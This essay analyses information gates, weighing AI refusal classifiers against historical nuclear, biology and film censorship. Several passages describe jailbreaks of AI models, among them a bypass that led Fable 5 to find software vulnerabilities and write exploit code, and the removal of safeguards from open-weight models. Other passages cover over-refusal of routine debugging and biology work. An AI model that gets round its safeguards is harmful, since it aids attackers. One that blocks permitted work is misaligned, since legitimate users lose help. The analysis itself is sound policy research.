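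Developers can't detect this discouragement by watching their refusal rates, which may fall when users leave. Suppose that 1,000 biologists each ask a chatbot 10 questions a day, and that the gate wrongly blocks 4% of these questions, or 400 a day, but blocks other users less often. If half of the biologists stop using the chatbot, the number of their questions wrongly blocked falls to 200 a day. The refusal rate across all users also falls, although the gate is no more accurate than before.

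### An experiment for a change of threshold

A developer could measure the chilling effect whenever it loosens a classifier by applying the new threshold to a randomly chosen half of its accounts and keeping the other half on the old one for, say, three months. Random assignment would rule out most of the rival explanations that weaken the older studies, because news, funding and new competitors would affect both halves alike.

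The most useful measure would be the number of questions biologists ask that both thresholds allow. If those under the stricter threshold ask fewer, the difference is a chilling effect, because the gate wouldn't have blocked those questions. The developer could also count how many users reword a blocked question, switch models, abandon a task or don't return the next month.

It would have to compare everyone in the two halves, not just the users who met a block, because those users tend to ask more questions, and more sensitive ones. For a similar reason, Gross didn't compare firms before and after their first secrecy order. A firm gets an order only when it is busy filing patents.

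A large company could manage the sample size needed. Suppose 60% of biologists under the looser threshold are still asking biology questions after three months, and 58% under the stricter one. The developer would need about 9,500 biologists in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it assigned whole laboratories together, which would be sensible because colleagues tell each other what the chatbot refuses. It would also need a short survey, since it can't tell from its own logs whether a missing user went to a competitor, did the work by hand or dropped the project.

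Without random groups, a developer could still learn from a large change that has already happened. For instance, when Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block in August 2026, it could have compared the change in biologists' use with the change in physicists' use over the same weeks. This would be weaker evidence, because a new model or a well-publicised complaint might affect biologists alone.

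### Discouragement on purpose

Rules can also encourage work by making clear what people may safely do. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of responding researchers thought the government should regulate the listed agents. Many also feared that accidentally breaking a rule would damage their careers. That fear is mainly a reason to make rules clearer, since researchers who know exactly what is allowed can work close to the limit. Verified access to an AI model could reassure researchers in a similar way, but less so while OpenAI still warns approved users that the system may refuse their requests.

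A gate is also meant to discourage some people. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from an American supplier. No law prohibited him from having them, and he eventually pleaded guilty only to wire fraud. If registration deters a buyer like Harris, or a laboratory that can't keep its freezers locked, the rule is working, but the papers that laboratory would have published would still count as a loss in any study that only counts papers.

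The experiment with two thresholds could partly separate the two kinds of discouragement, because the developer could see which topics people asked about less. A drop in questions about making a virus spread more easily would be much less worrying than a drop in questions about storing vaccines. But some questions could come from either a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and for those the developer would have to find out who had stopped asking.

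## Does restricted information get out anyway?

Gregory Breit's committee on fission papers ran one of the most successful publication gates on record. Within a few weeks in the summer of 1940, it was keeping nearly all sensitive American fission research out of print, without a law or any officials involved. *Physical Review* announced the discovery of plutonium only several months after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, according to karvind's *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*. The restriction lasted about five years, until the bomb was used. The government issued its own technical history of the project three days after Nagasaki (Wellerstein 2012, *A tale of openness and secrecy*).

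An attempt the year before had collapsed within weeks. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard and his friends won support in the United States and Britain for holding back fission papers, but a French team led by Frédéric Joliot refused in early April 1939. One reason was a mistaken news release that led the French to think Americans had already published the same result. Later that month the French published an estimate that convinced many physicists a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

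Szilard's plan needed the agreement of every laboratory that could make the discovery, so one refusal was enough to end it. By mid-1940 the war had removed most of that problem. The German government had stopped open publication in autumn 1939, according to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023). Physicists in Britain and France had also stopped publishing, so Breit mainly had to persuade Americans.

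### Did the missing measurement mislead Germany?

Much of the case for the wartime secrecy rests on a graphite measurement that Enrico Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson made in spring 1940. Quist considered the paper reporting it the most important one withheld. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, but gave in when a senior colleague asked. German scientists gave up on graphite after their own measurement was discouraging. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

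Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the measurements in the German reports. They found that in December 1939 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, had predicted the same value that Fermi obtained four months later. Germany therefore already had the number, but its own experiment contradicted it. The American figure was also unreliable. Park and colleagues think it resulted from experimental errors, and a repeat in 1942 gave a considerably higher value.

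The Germans also found out what had gone wrong within months, when another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected impurities in the graphite. The army acknowledged the impurities in its February 1942 review but still ruled graphite out, because it thought purer material was practically impossible to make. American graphite became good enough only after physicists found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania and the government gave its production top priority. Germany had lost its American imports in January 1940 and was short of the same raw material for making steel. The story of the damaging mistake came largely from Heisenberg, who had reason after the war to blame a colleague.

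This is strong evidence against the claim that one withheld number kept Germany from building a reactor. At most, an American paper in mid-1940 might have led the Germans to look for impurities sooner, while the army was still interested. But it is hard to see how they would have used a better measurement. Popp and de Klerk estimate that the German project had fewer than 100 people and spent about $2 million, a thousandth of what the Americans spent. They also argue that the scientists deliberately avoided success, but this is harder to establish because the evidence is mostly work the scientists didn't do. A rival's failure is weak evidence about the value of secrecy if the rival also lacked materials, money and political support.

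### What the silence gave away

American secrecy about nuclear research alerted a Soviet physicist to the work it was meant to hide. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts.

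Flerov could draw this conclusion because the field had been so active. Suppose a journal normally prints an average of one paper a month on a subject. If papers arrive at random, the chance of a whole year without one is

e^−12 ≈ 0.0006%

A reader could therefore rule out bad luck. War work was a more plausible innocent explanation, since many physicists had left their usual research for radar. But that should have reduced publication in other branches of physics too, so a careful reader could test the explanation by comparing them.

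Flerov's letter was not the Kremlin's only warning. Högselius and Klüppelberg report in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, scientists and intelligence reports prodded Stalin into starting a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Nobody can separate the effect of the letter from that of the spies. Still, a junior officer with a few magazines had worked out that a programme existed, though the Americans were trying hard to hide it. He had not learned any of the withheld results, because a gap in publication can show that research is under way but not what it has found.

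Withholding papers reveals less if harmless ones on the same subject keep appearing. Breit's committee did let some through, but too few to keep Flerov from noticing that others were missing. A chatbot's refusal can be revealing on a smaller scale, because the user can infer that the developer considers that particular answer dangerous. A general answer that omits the sensitive details gives the user less of a clue.

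### Secrets that outsiders worked out

A secret can also get out without a leak if people can reconstruct it from public information. In autumn 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, four of them graduate students, set out to show that this was possible for the atomic bomb, which none of them had worked on. According to Wellerstein, they read pre-war papers and the government's published history, filled the gaps with their own reasoning, and wrote a book. One chapter described, in simplified form, a design idea that was still secret.

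The publisher's advisers were worried, and the physicists agreed to let the War Department see their manuscript. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, warned that asking for specific cuts would reveal the secret, and advised making no comment. An official instead accused the physicists of seeing secret reports, because they had used a secret technical term and given a secret production rate. They replied that the term was in the dictionary and the rate had been in *The New York Times*.

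The authors agreed to remove the section. The idea stayed officially secret until 1951, when the government declassified it for use as evidence in the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were accused of spying for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had already shown that it could use the technique, so by then the restriction was mainly keeping the idea from everyone else.

The case is imperfect evidence that public sources were enough. William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked on the bomb, suspected the group of testing its guesses on former Los Alamos physicists and watching their reactions. If he was right, the group had help from people who knew the answer.

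The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory ran a more controlled test called the Nth Country Experiment. It hired physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive of military value using only unclassified information. They had basic computing and technical support. The work ran from May 1964 to April 1967 and took about three person-years. The public summary is heavily redacted, but the laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible.

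The experiment involved one team of trained physicists, and nobody built the device, so it can't show how many groups would have succeeded. It suggests that by the mid-1960s secrecy about basic design delayed a capable team by a few years rather than stopping it. A country would still have needed the nuclear material. *Restricting dangerous research* lists the mines, reactors and specialised equipment this requires among the reasons that nuclear secrecy was feasible, since they are hard to build and relatively easy to detect. Some of the apparent success of nuclear secrecy was therefore due to the difficulty of obtaining the material.

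In 1979 the US government asked a court to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had written it from unclassified documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. Under the born-secret rule, it didn't matter where he had found the information. That March a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine from printing the article. The judge accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help another country get a hydrogen bomb sooner.

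The order held for about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, another amateur researcher, that contained similar information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court ruled on whether the law could silence a writer who had never had access to secrets. The lawsuit also made the article much more famous and gave people reason to think Morland had got something right.

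### Harmless parts

Morland's article illustrates how items that are harmless separately can be harmful together. This is a problem for any gate, because a reviewer who judges each item alone can't see the danger.

Two papers from 1940 show how this happens. In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a manuscript predicting that a reactor would produce a new element capable of fission. Turner had not realised that this was the easiest route to a bomb, but Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back. In mid-June *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted. Weart says they hadn't seen the connection with fission. A reviewer might well have passed the letter without having read Turner's manuscript, which would have made the letter's importance much easier to see. Physicists as far away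 as Britain protested its publication, which helped Breit win support for the committee.

Let h(X) be the harm that people could do with a set of items X, and let P be everything already public. The quantity that matters for a new item A is

added harm = h(P with A) − h(P)

A reviewer who looks at A alone estimates h(A) instead, which may be close to zero even when the added harm is large. The added harm is extremely difficult to work out, because a field with 1,000 published papers has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible sets of three. The reviewer would also have to guess what somebody might publish next year, because an item that is safe today can complete a dangerous combination later.

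One response is to block everything on the subject, as US nuclear law does, but this produces many false positives. Another is to block only the item that completes the set. This blocks much less, but its author can fairly object that the item contains nothing dangerous. American officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new. That helps with a single article like Morland's, but not with a reader who collects the facts themselves.

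A chatbot makes the problem worse in one way, because it was trained on much of the public literature and can combine pieces of information that the physicists at Livermore had to find and fit together themselves. If a user asks for the finished combination, the developer can at least judge it as a whole. It is harder to catch a user who asks for the pieces one at a time. A developer can check an account's history for this, but can't see what the same person asked another company's model. People have also bypassed AI filters outright, including in tests that the developers paid for.

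### When another model will answer

Many people blocked by a gate can get what they want elsewhere. Foreign companies undermined American export limits on encryption by offering an alternative source. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer can't take back downloaded copies, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that users can remove the model's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them.

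The open-weight models that Marshall and colleagues tested also started with weaker safeguards. In their BioTIER test, the strictest of them refused 47.1% of the dangerous biology questions, about half the rate of the strictest closed models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions. Marshall and colleagues also tested "model shopping", or putting each question to several models. Six models together answered 388 questions, only nine more than DeepSeek-V3.1, so a user gains little by trying several. But the count includes wrong answers, and an answer from an older model may be of little use.

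A capable model with the same gap would be more worrying, and some evidence suggests one exists. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

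How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. SecureBio puts the lag at around four months and concludes that, with a lag that short, even the strictest closed models offer "little practical security". The BioTIER paper takes the four-month figure from a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group. That estimate compares open and closed models in general, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

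AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to use, with a long run of the simulated attack costing an estimated $46, compared with about $85 on the closed models. AISI warned that the results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

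Open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, but a gate can stay useful for longer than that because the closed models keep improving. Suppose a closed model can first do some dangerous task in January, and an open-weight model can do it in June. For those five months, a gate on that task withholds a capability that open-weight models lack. From June the gate mostly sends people to the open-weight model, but by then the closed model may have learned a more dangerous task that only the gate keeps out of reach.

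### When a gate still helps

Two quantities determine how much harm a gate prevents when there is a substitute. Let m be the share of blocked attackers who switch to the substitute, and q the share of the blocked model's help that it gives them. Then

share of harm prevented = 1 − m × q

The figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | m | q | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined attackers, and a substitute that is nearly as good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% |
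| Determined attackers, and a much weaker substitute | 0.9 | 0.3 | 73% |
| Attackers who mostly give up, and a substitute that is nearly as good | 0.3 | 0.9 | 73% |

In the earlier example of a gate with 9.5 correct blocks and 500 wrong ones, a correct block had to prevent about 53 times as much harm as a wrong one caused. That calculation assumed a blocked attacker had no substitute. With one, the ratio rises to about 277 in the first row and 72 in the other two.

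A developer can estimate q by testing open-weight models, but m is much harder to estimate, and there doesn't appear to be a published figure. Unskilled people are the most likely to give up, and they need the most help. The Livermore physicists could work out in a few years what secrecy withheld, which someone without their training couldn't do. But even an unskilled person can ask another chatbot the same question, since, as Marshall and colleagues note, model shopping takes no expertise beyond knowing which models exist.

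Delay is valuable if defenders can use the time. AISI describes the lag as a preparation period, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have something similar without the safeguards. Four months is plenty for a software company that can fix a flaw in a week, provided its customers install the fix, but much too short for replacing widely used cryptography. If the lag for codebreaking is similar to the one for hacking, an ability that closed models gained in autumn 2026 would reach open-weight models by mid-2027, well before the federal deadline of 2030.

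When people know of an equally good substitute, a gate mostly sends them there. It can then do more harm than good, because it still wrongly blocks legitimate researchers, and the developer loses the chance to notice a dangerous user who is now working on a private computer. An uplift rule, which blocks only help that users couldn't get elsewhere, would avoid much of this, but it is very hard to apply. Anthropic wanted such a rule for finding software flaws.

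Marshall and colleagues would rather close the gap by having all developers refuse the same small set of questions. If every capable model did so, an attacker would gain nothing by trying another one. The plan has the same weakness as Szilard's in 1939, because a single developer that publishes a capable model without safeguards can supply everyone. Even when developers do train a model to refuse, AISI found that people with access to its parameters can often reverse that training easily. Marshall and colleagues therefore also recommend leaving the most dangerous material out of the training data. Someone who downloads such a model can remove its refusals, but would still have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

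## Do the boundaries stay where they were set?

A gate can lose much of its value without anyone touching it, as happens when an open-weight model catches up with a closed one. What the gate blocks can change as well, whether or not anyone rewrites the rule. This is drift, and it happens in four ways:

- The list grows. American rules on dangerous biology covered 15 microbes and toxins in 2012 and more than 80 in 2024.
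- Reviewers apply the same rule more strictly. Anthropic never meant to block debugging, but a classifier it added in summer 2026 made Claude Fable 5 interrupt debugging more often.
- Reviewers apply the same rule more loosely. Violent films that would once have received an R rating in the United States came to receive a PG-13.
- The world changes around a fixed rule. The efficiency threshold for solar cells in the 1971 patent list would now cover ordinary rooftop panels.

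### Biology rules after 2012

The 2012 policy on dual-use biology covered a project only if it combined one of 15 agents with one of seven effects. In May 2024 the White House science office published a replacement with two categories. Category 1 still required both an agent and an effect, but the number of agents and toxins rose to over 80, according to the University of Georgia's *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*. Category 2 covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic and those that an experiment might make capable of causing one.

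The real growth was in the list of agents. The list of effects also went from seven to nine, but most of that increase comes from splitting old entries, as the side-by-side comparison in *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* (Bohn, Betteken and colleagues, 2025) shows. Resisting treatment and escaping detection, for example, used to be a single effect.

West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, warned that the policy "vastly expands" what universities must review, including previously exempt work with small amounts of toxins. Early counts from two universities were fairly modest. Cornell identified 22 research groups with relevant agents, and Penn State found eight affected projects.

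The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, the White House ordered that it be revised or replaced within 120 days and that funding stop for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The University of Georgia nevertheless told its researchers that both the policy and the order had taken effect.

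The replacement came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

| | 2012 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 | Over 80, plus possible pandemic pathogens | Any that can cause harm |
| Effects | 7 | 9, plus 4 for pandemic pathogens | 7 |
| Usual result for a project that qualifies | A plan to reduce the risk | A plan, with more review for Category 2 | No federal funding |

The rules that followed the order of May 2025 are broader than the ones it stopped, even though the order looked like a reversal. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists almost the same seven effects as the 2012 rules, but weakening a vaccine now counts even if the work has a clinical or agricultural justification, which would have exempted it in 2012. Reviewers must instead weigh the medical benefit against the risk. A footnote also adds mirror organisms,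 which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

Dropping the list of agents closes the gap that the mousepox experiment exposed, since the policy now applies to anything that can harm an animal. But the list had also kept out routine work, such as giving laboratory bacteria resistance to an antibiotic. Its exclusion now depends on whether it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's example is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, which leaves reviewers considerable discretion. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, thought the policy could prove either too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

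The U.S. government expressly left the tuberculosis bacterium off the Category 1 list in 2024. Yet about half of the 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, as 虎嗅网 points out.

By early December 2026 the July policy had replaced the earlier ones, but its review system may not have been running. Funding agencies had until mid-November to tell universities how to apply the policy, though another passage in it allows 180 days, or until mid-January. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave the November date as the one when the policy would take effect. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), every flagged project stays paused until the agency sets its own requirements. It doesn't appear to have published them, so the 2025 pause still applies to those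 projects.

### More violence under the same rating

American film ratings drifted the other way. A PG-13 rating warns parents of younger children but lets anyone in, while an R rating requires anyone under 17 to bring an adult. In 2004 Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health compared the ratings of 1,906 films released between 1992 and 2003 with content descriptions from two independent services, Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!. According to The Harvard Crimson, they found that violence and sex had increased in PG films, sex and profanity in R films, and all three in PG-13 films. The Harvard Gazette (2004) quotes Thompson's conclusion that "ratings creep has occurred over the last decade".

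Jack Valenti, who developed the rating system in 1968, called the study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that every decade was the same. He asked whether society still had the same "acceptability bar" as 15 years earlier. His reply implies that a rating is a forecast of what today's parents will accept, so the board should change its standards as parents change. But this would mislead a parent who relies on what PG-13 meant ten years ago. The two sides disagreed about what a rating was supposed to mean, so the same evidence could show either that the board was failing or that it was doing its job.

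*The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* examined explicit violence and sex in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. It found that violence that would once have earned a film an R increasingly appeared in PG-13 films, while explicit sex stayed in R films. A general relaxation of taste doesn't easily explain this difference, though American parents may have become more tolerant of violence but not of sex. In 2013, the psychologist Brad Bushman and colleagues, who checked violent scenes for guns in five-minute segments of film, reported that gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985.

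A rise in a rating's average violence score doesn't prove that films became more violent or that the board relaxed its standards. Suppose three R films score 5, 7 and 9 for violence, and three PG-13 films score 2, 3 and 4. If the board moves the film that scores 5 down to PG-13, the R average rises from 7 to 8 and the PG-13 average from 3 to 3.5, although no film has become more violent. The PG-13 average can also rise while the board's standards stay the same, if studios make more films just inside the limit. The 855-film study is stronger evidence that the boundary moved because its researchers also looked at which ratings the board was assigning.

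### Rules with an expiry date

Under the executive order on classification, most historically valuable records lose their secrecy automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, unless an agency has an exemption. Restricted Data has no such date, so officials have to release nuclear facts one decision at a time. The Department of Energy publishes a list of those decisions going back to 1946.

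An expiry date shrinks a list only if keeping an item on it takes more effort than letting it lapse. Agencies can keep renewing patent secrecy orders, for instance, so their one-year limit hasn't stopped the number in force from rising. The 2026 biology policy requires a review at least every four years, which is weaker than an expiry date because the policy stays in force if the review is late. The government was more than ten months late with the policy itself.

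### One bypass and a wider gate

Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

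Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8 also spotted these vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker essentially no capability that other models didn't already provide.

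Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also caused more wrong blocks during routine coding and debugging, adding to those caused by the wide safety margin Fable 5 had had since launch.

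The new classifier made the gate worse if judged by uplift alone, because it blocked more harmless work and withheld nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. But it probably helped end a suspension that had kept every user off the model for nearly three weeks. This account comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the bypass look minor. The company reports that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government doesn't appear to have published its reasons for the order.

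### A baseline that moves

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. These scores add up to the grade, except that a jailbreak offering nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0 without further scoring. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives the examples of a public prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack, which gets a 4, and a standard database attack copied from common tutorials, which gets a 0.

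The same output scores lower over time because existing tools improve, so a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell today would get a 0. The Amazon bypass would presumably have scored 0 or close to it from the start.

Assessors can raise a grade if they think the scores understate the danger, for instance because nobody can fix the weakness soon, but Anthropic doesn't let them lower it. Even so, progress elsewhere makes each later assessment more lenient.

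A moving baseline avoids pointless blocks, but it also lets many small steps add up. Suppose a developer blocks help only if it scores more than 10 points above the best available tool, and each new model scores 5 points above the last. No release reaches the limit, but after ten releases the public has access to help that scores 50 points higher than at the start. A developer's own earlier models also count as available tools, so each release makes the next one look safer. An assessor could catch this by comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date as well as with current ones.

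### Gates that narrowed again

Anthropic expected from the start to loosen Fable 5's gate. In its launch announcement, it called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal" and said it aimed to reduce false positives. Over the next six months, the boundary moved in both directions.

| 2026 | Change to Anthropic's gate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | New classifier for the bypass that Amazon reported | Blocks more |
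| August | New rules for the biology classifier | Blocks less |
| Release of Fable 5.1 | Users may look for software vulnerabilities | Blocks less |
| December | Ban on new attacks on widely used cryptography | Blocks more |

For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the written rules for what the classifier should block, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, retrained the classifier on new examples, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. The retrained classifier still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

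Anthropic reported a 60% cut in cybersecurity false positives for Fable 5.1. Part of that cut came from changing the rule on finding vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't show how much better the classifier had become at telling permitted requests from prohibited ones.

### Who gets the blame

A reviewer who releases something dangerous may face an inquiry, but one who blocks something harmless usually hears only from its author. If the reasons are secret, nobody else can tell that the block was a mistake. This gives reviewers a reason to become stricter over time, even if the rule stays the same.

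The penalties in the 2026 biology policy create this pressure. Scientists who apply for federal money must declare whether their work might count as dangerous. The new review body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year, and a scientist who wrongly answers "no" can lose up to five years of federal funding for life sciences. The policy has no such audit for unnecessary "yes" answers, which mainly lead to paperwork and a review meant to take about 90 days.

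Suppose a "yes" costs three months, a wrong "no" costs 60 months if an audit finds it, and the chance of an audit is 25%. Declaring the project is then the better choice whenever the chance that it counts as dangerous is above

3 / (0.25 × 60) = 20%

A university that could lose the funding of 100 such laboratories over one wrong answer would want a declaration even if the chance that one was required were only 0.2%. Officials would probably treat honest mistakes more gently, and answering "yes" also carries a risk, because the project may then be rejected. But the arithmetic explains a worry that Bohn and colleagues had already raised about the 2024 policy, that university leaders would "overprotect" and send far more work to review than the policy required.

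Reviewers who want the work to go ahead have the opposite incentive. The film industry runs its own rating board, and a PG-13 rating lets a studio sell tickets to unaccompanied teenagers. Under the earlier biology rules, agencies that funded research also helped decide which projects needed special scrutiny. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the federal panel for the riskiest experiments reviewed only a handful and allowed almost all of them. That could mean there were few dangerous proposals, but critics took it as evidence that the rules were too weak. The 2026 policy assigns the review to an independent body.

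AI developers face both pressures. A wrong block annoys a paying customer, who can see it happened and switch to a competitor. A bypass that the government learns about can get the whole product pulled from the market, as happened to Anthropic in June. In the six months after Fable 5's launch, the gate's coverage expanded after a reported bypass and after discoveries in codebreaking, and it shrank after complaints about wrong blocks. Four changes at one company are too few to establish a pattern, but they are what we would expect from these incentives.

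### How to detect drift

A change in the share of material that a gate blocks doesn't show that its boundary has moved, because people may be submitting different things. Israel's censor cut or banned a much larger share of articles in 2024 than in a typical earlier year, but journalists also write more articles that could harm the army when the country is at war.

A software gate makes it possible to separate the two causes. Let B(gate, traffic) be the share of a set of requests that a version of the gate blocks. Then

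total change = [B(new, old) − B(old, old)] + [B(new, new) − B(new, old)]

The first bracket compares two versions of the gate on the same old requests, so it measures drift. The second compares the new version's results on old and new requests, so it measures how the users have changed. Suppose the old gate blocked 0.5% of last year's requests, and the new one would have blocked 0.4% of them but blocks 0.6% of this year's. The refusal rate has risen by 0.1 percentage points even though the gate has become more lenient, because users are asking more sensitive questions.

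A developer that doesn't keep old traffic can use a fixed set of test cases and score it at every update. Comparing decisions case by case is more informative than comparing totals. Suppose an old gate blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless cases and a new one blocks 35. If the new gate releases 5 of the original 20 and blocks 20 others, then 20 of the 25 changed decisions are new blocks. If the update were equally likely to change a decision in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

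Outsiders can do this too. SecureBio retested Gemini 3.1 Pro and found it much stricter, and someone could repeat the July 2026 medical test of Fable 5 on each new version.

Each case needs two labels to distinguish the kinds of drift, one for what the written rule requires and one for how much uplift the answer gives at the time of the test. If the rule label changes, the list has changed. If the rule label stays the same but the gate's decision changes, the gate is applying the rule more strictly or more loosely. If only the uplift label changes, as with Log4Shell, outside circumstances have changed and somebody should reconsider the rule.

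A fixed set of test questions also becomes less useful over time, because the questions can leak into a model's training data and won't cover dangers discovered later. The developer therefore has to add new cases and report them separately, since mixing them into the old score would hide the change that score was meant to measure.

Human boards can run a rougher version by re-reviewing old cases. A film board could ask new raters to rate films from 1992 without telling them the original ratings. Obscure films would work better, because raters might recognise famous ones. If the new raters gave a PG-13 to many films originally rated R, the board's line would have moved, regardless of what studios had made since.

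## Which checks on reviewers have worked?

Finding a reviewer's mistakes does little good unless somebody can make the reviewer correct them. A check on reviewers can set a deadline, shift the burden of proof, give the final decision to somebody independent, or open the rules and decisions to outsiders. American film censorship is the clearest test, because the Supreme Court imposed several of these checks at once in 1965 and one state's censors then worked under them for 16 years.

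### Maryland's film censors

In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who owned a cinema in Baltimore, challenged Maryland's film censorship law by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to the state's board of censors. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland (1965)* describes the film as an unobjectionable French film. Maryland conceded that the board would have licensed it, but convicted him for not submitting it.

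In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Freedman's conviction. It let states keep requiring exhibitors to submit films for review, but only if the procedure met three conditions.

The censor had to decide within a short fixed time and had to go to court to ban a film. Maryland's old law gave the board no deadline, and a ban stood until the exhibitor sued and won. The Court thought a board whose business was censorship might care less about free expression than a judge would. It noted that Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case. There were only three, and exhibitors presumably appealed when they had a strong case, so the board's ordinary decisions were probably better than those reversals suggest.

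The censor also had to prove that the law didn't protect the film. Under the old law the exhibitor had to persuade the court, which few had reason to attempt. Let V be what a film is worth to one cinema, q the chance of winning and c the cost of the case. Suing makes financial sense only if

q × V > c

Suppose a banned film is worth $2,000 to an exhibitor who has an 80% chance of overturning the ban in court. That justifies spending up to $1,600 on the case. If the case costs $3,000, the exhibitor gives up and a ban that is probably wrong survives. Making the board sue puts much of the cost on the side that wants the ban.

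Finally, the courts had to rule promptly. In the only reported case that gave dates, the first ruling took four months and the final one six, by which time audiences may have lost interest in the film.

Maryland rewrote its law the next month. The new timetable, reproduced in the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1988* (1988), gave the board five days to review a film and three more to go to court. The judge then had five days to hold a hearing and two more to rule, so an exhibitor would have a court ruling in about 15 days.

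The new rules made a difference. According to *Star v. Preller* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 1972), an early case went from submission to final appeal in 71 days, including ten days of delay by the exhibitor. Maryland's highest court watched that film in the morning, heard the lawyers and overturned the ban the same afternoon. The burden of proof mattered too. In *Leighton v. Maryland State Board of Censors* (1966), the Supreme Court of Maryland overturned a ban on the film *Dirty Girls* because the board had offered no evidence of obscenity beyond the film itself.

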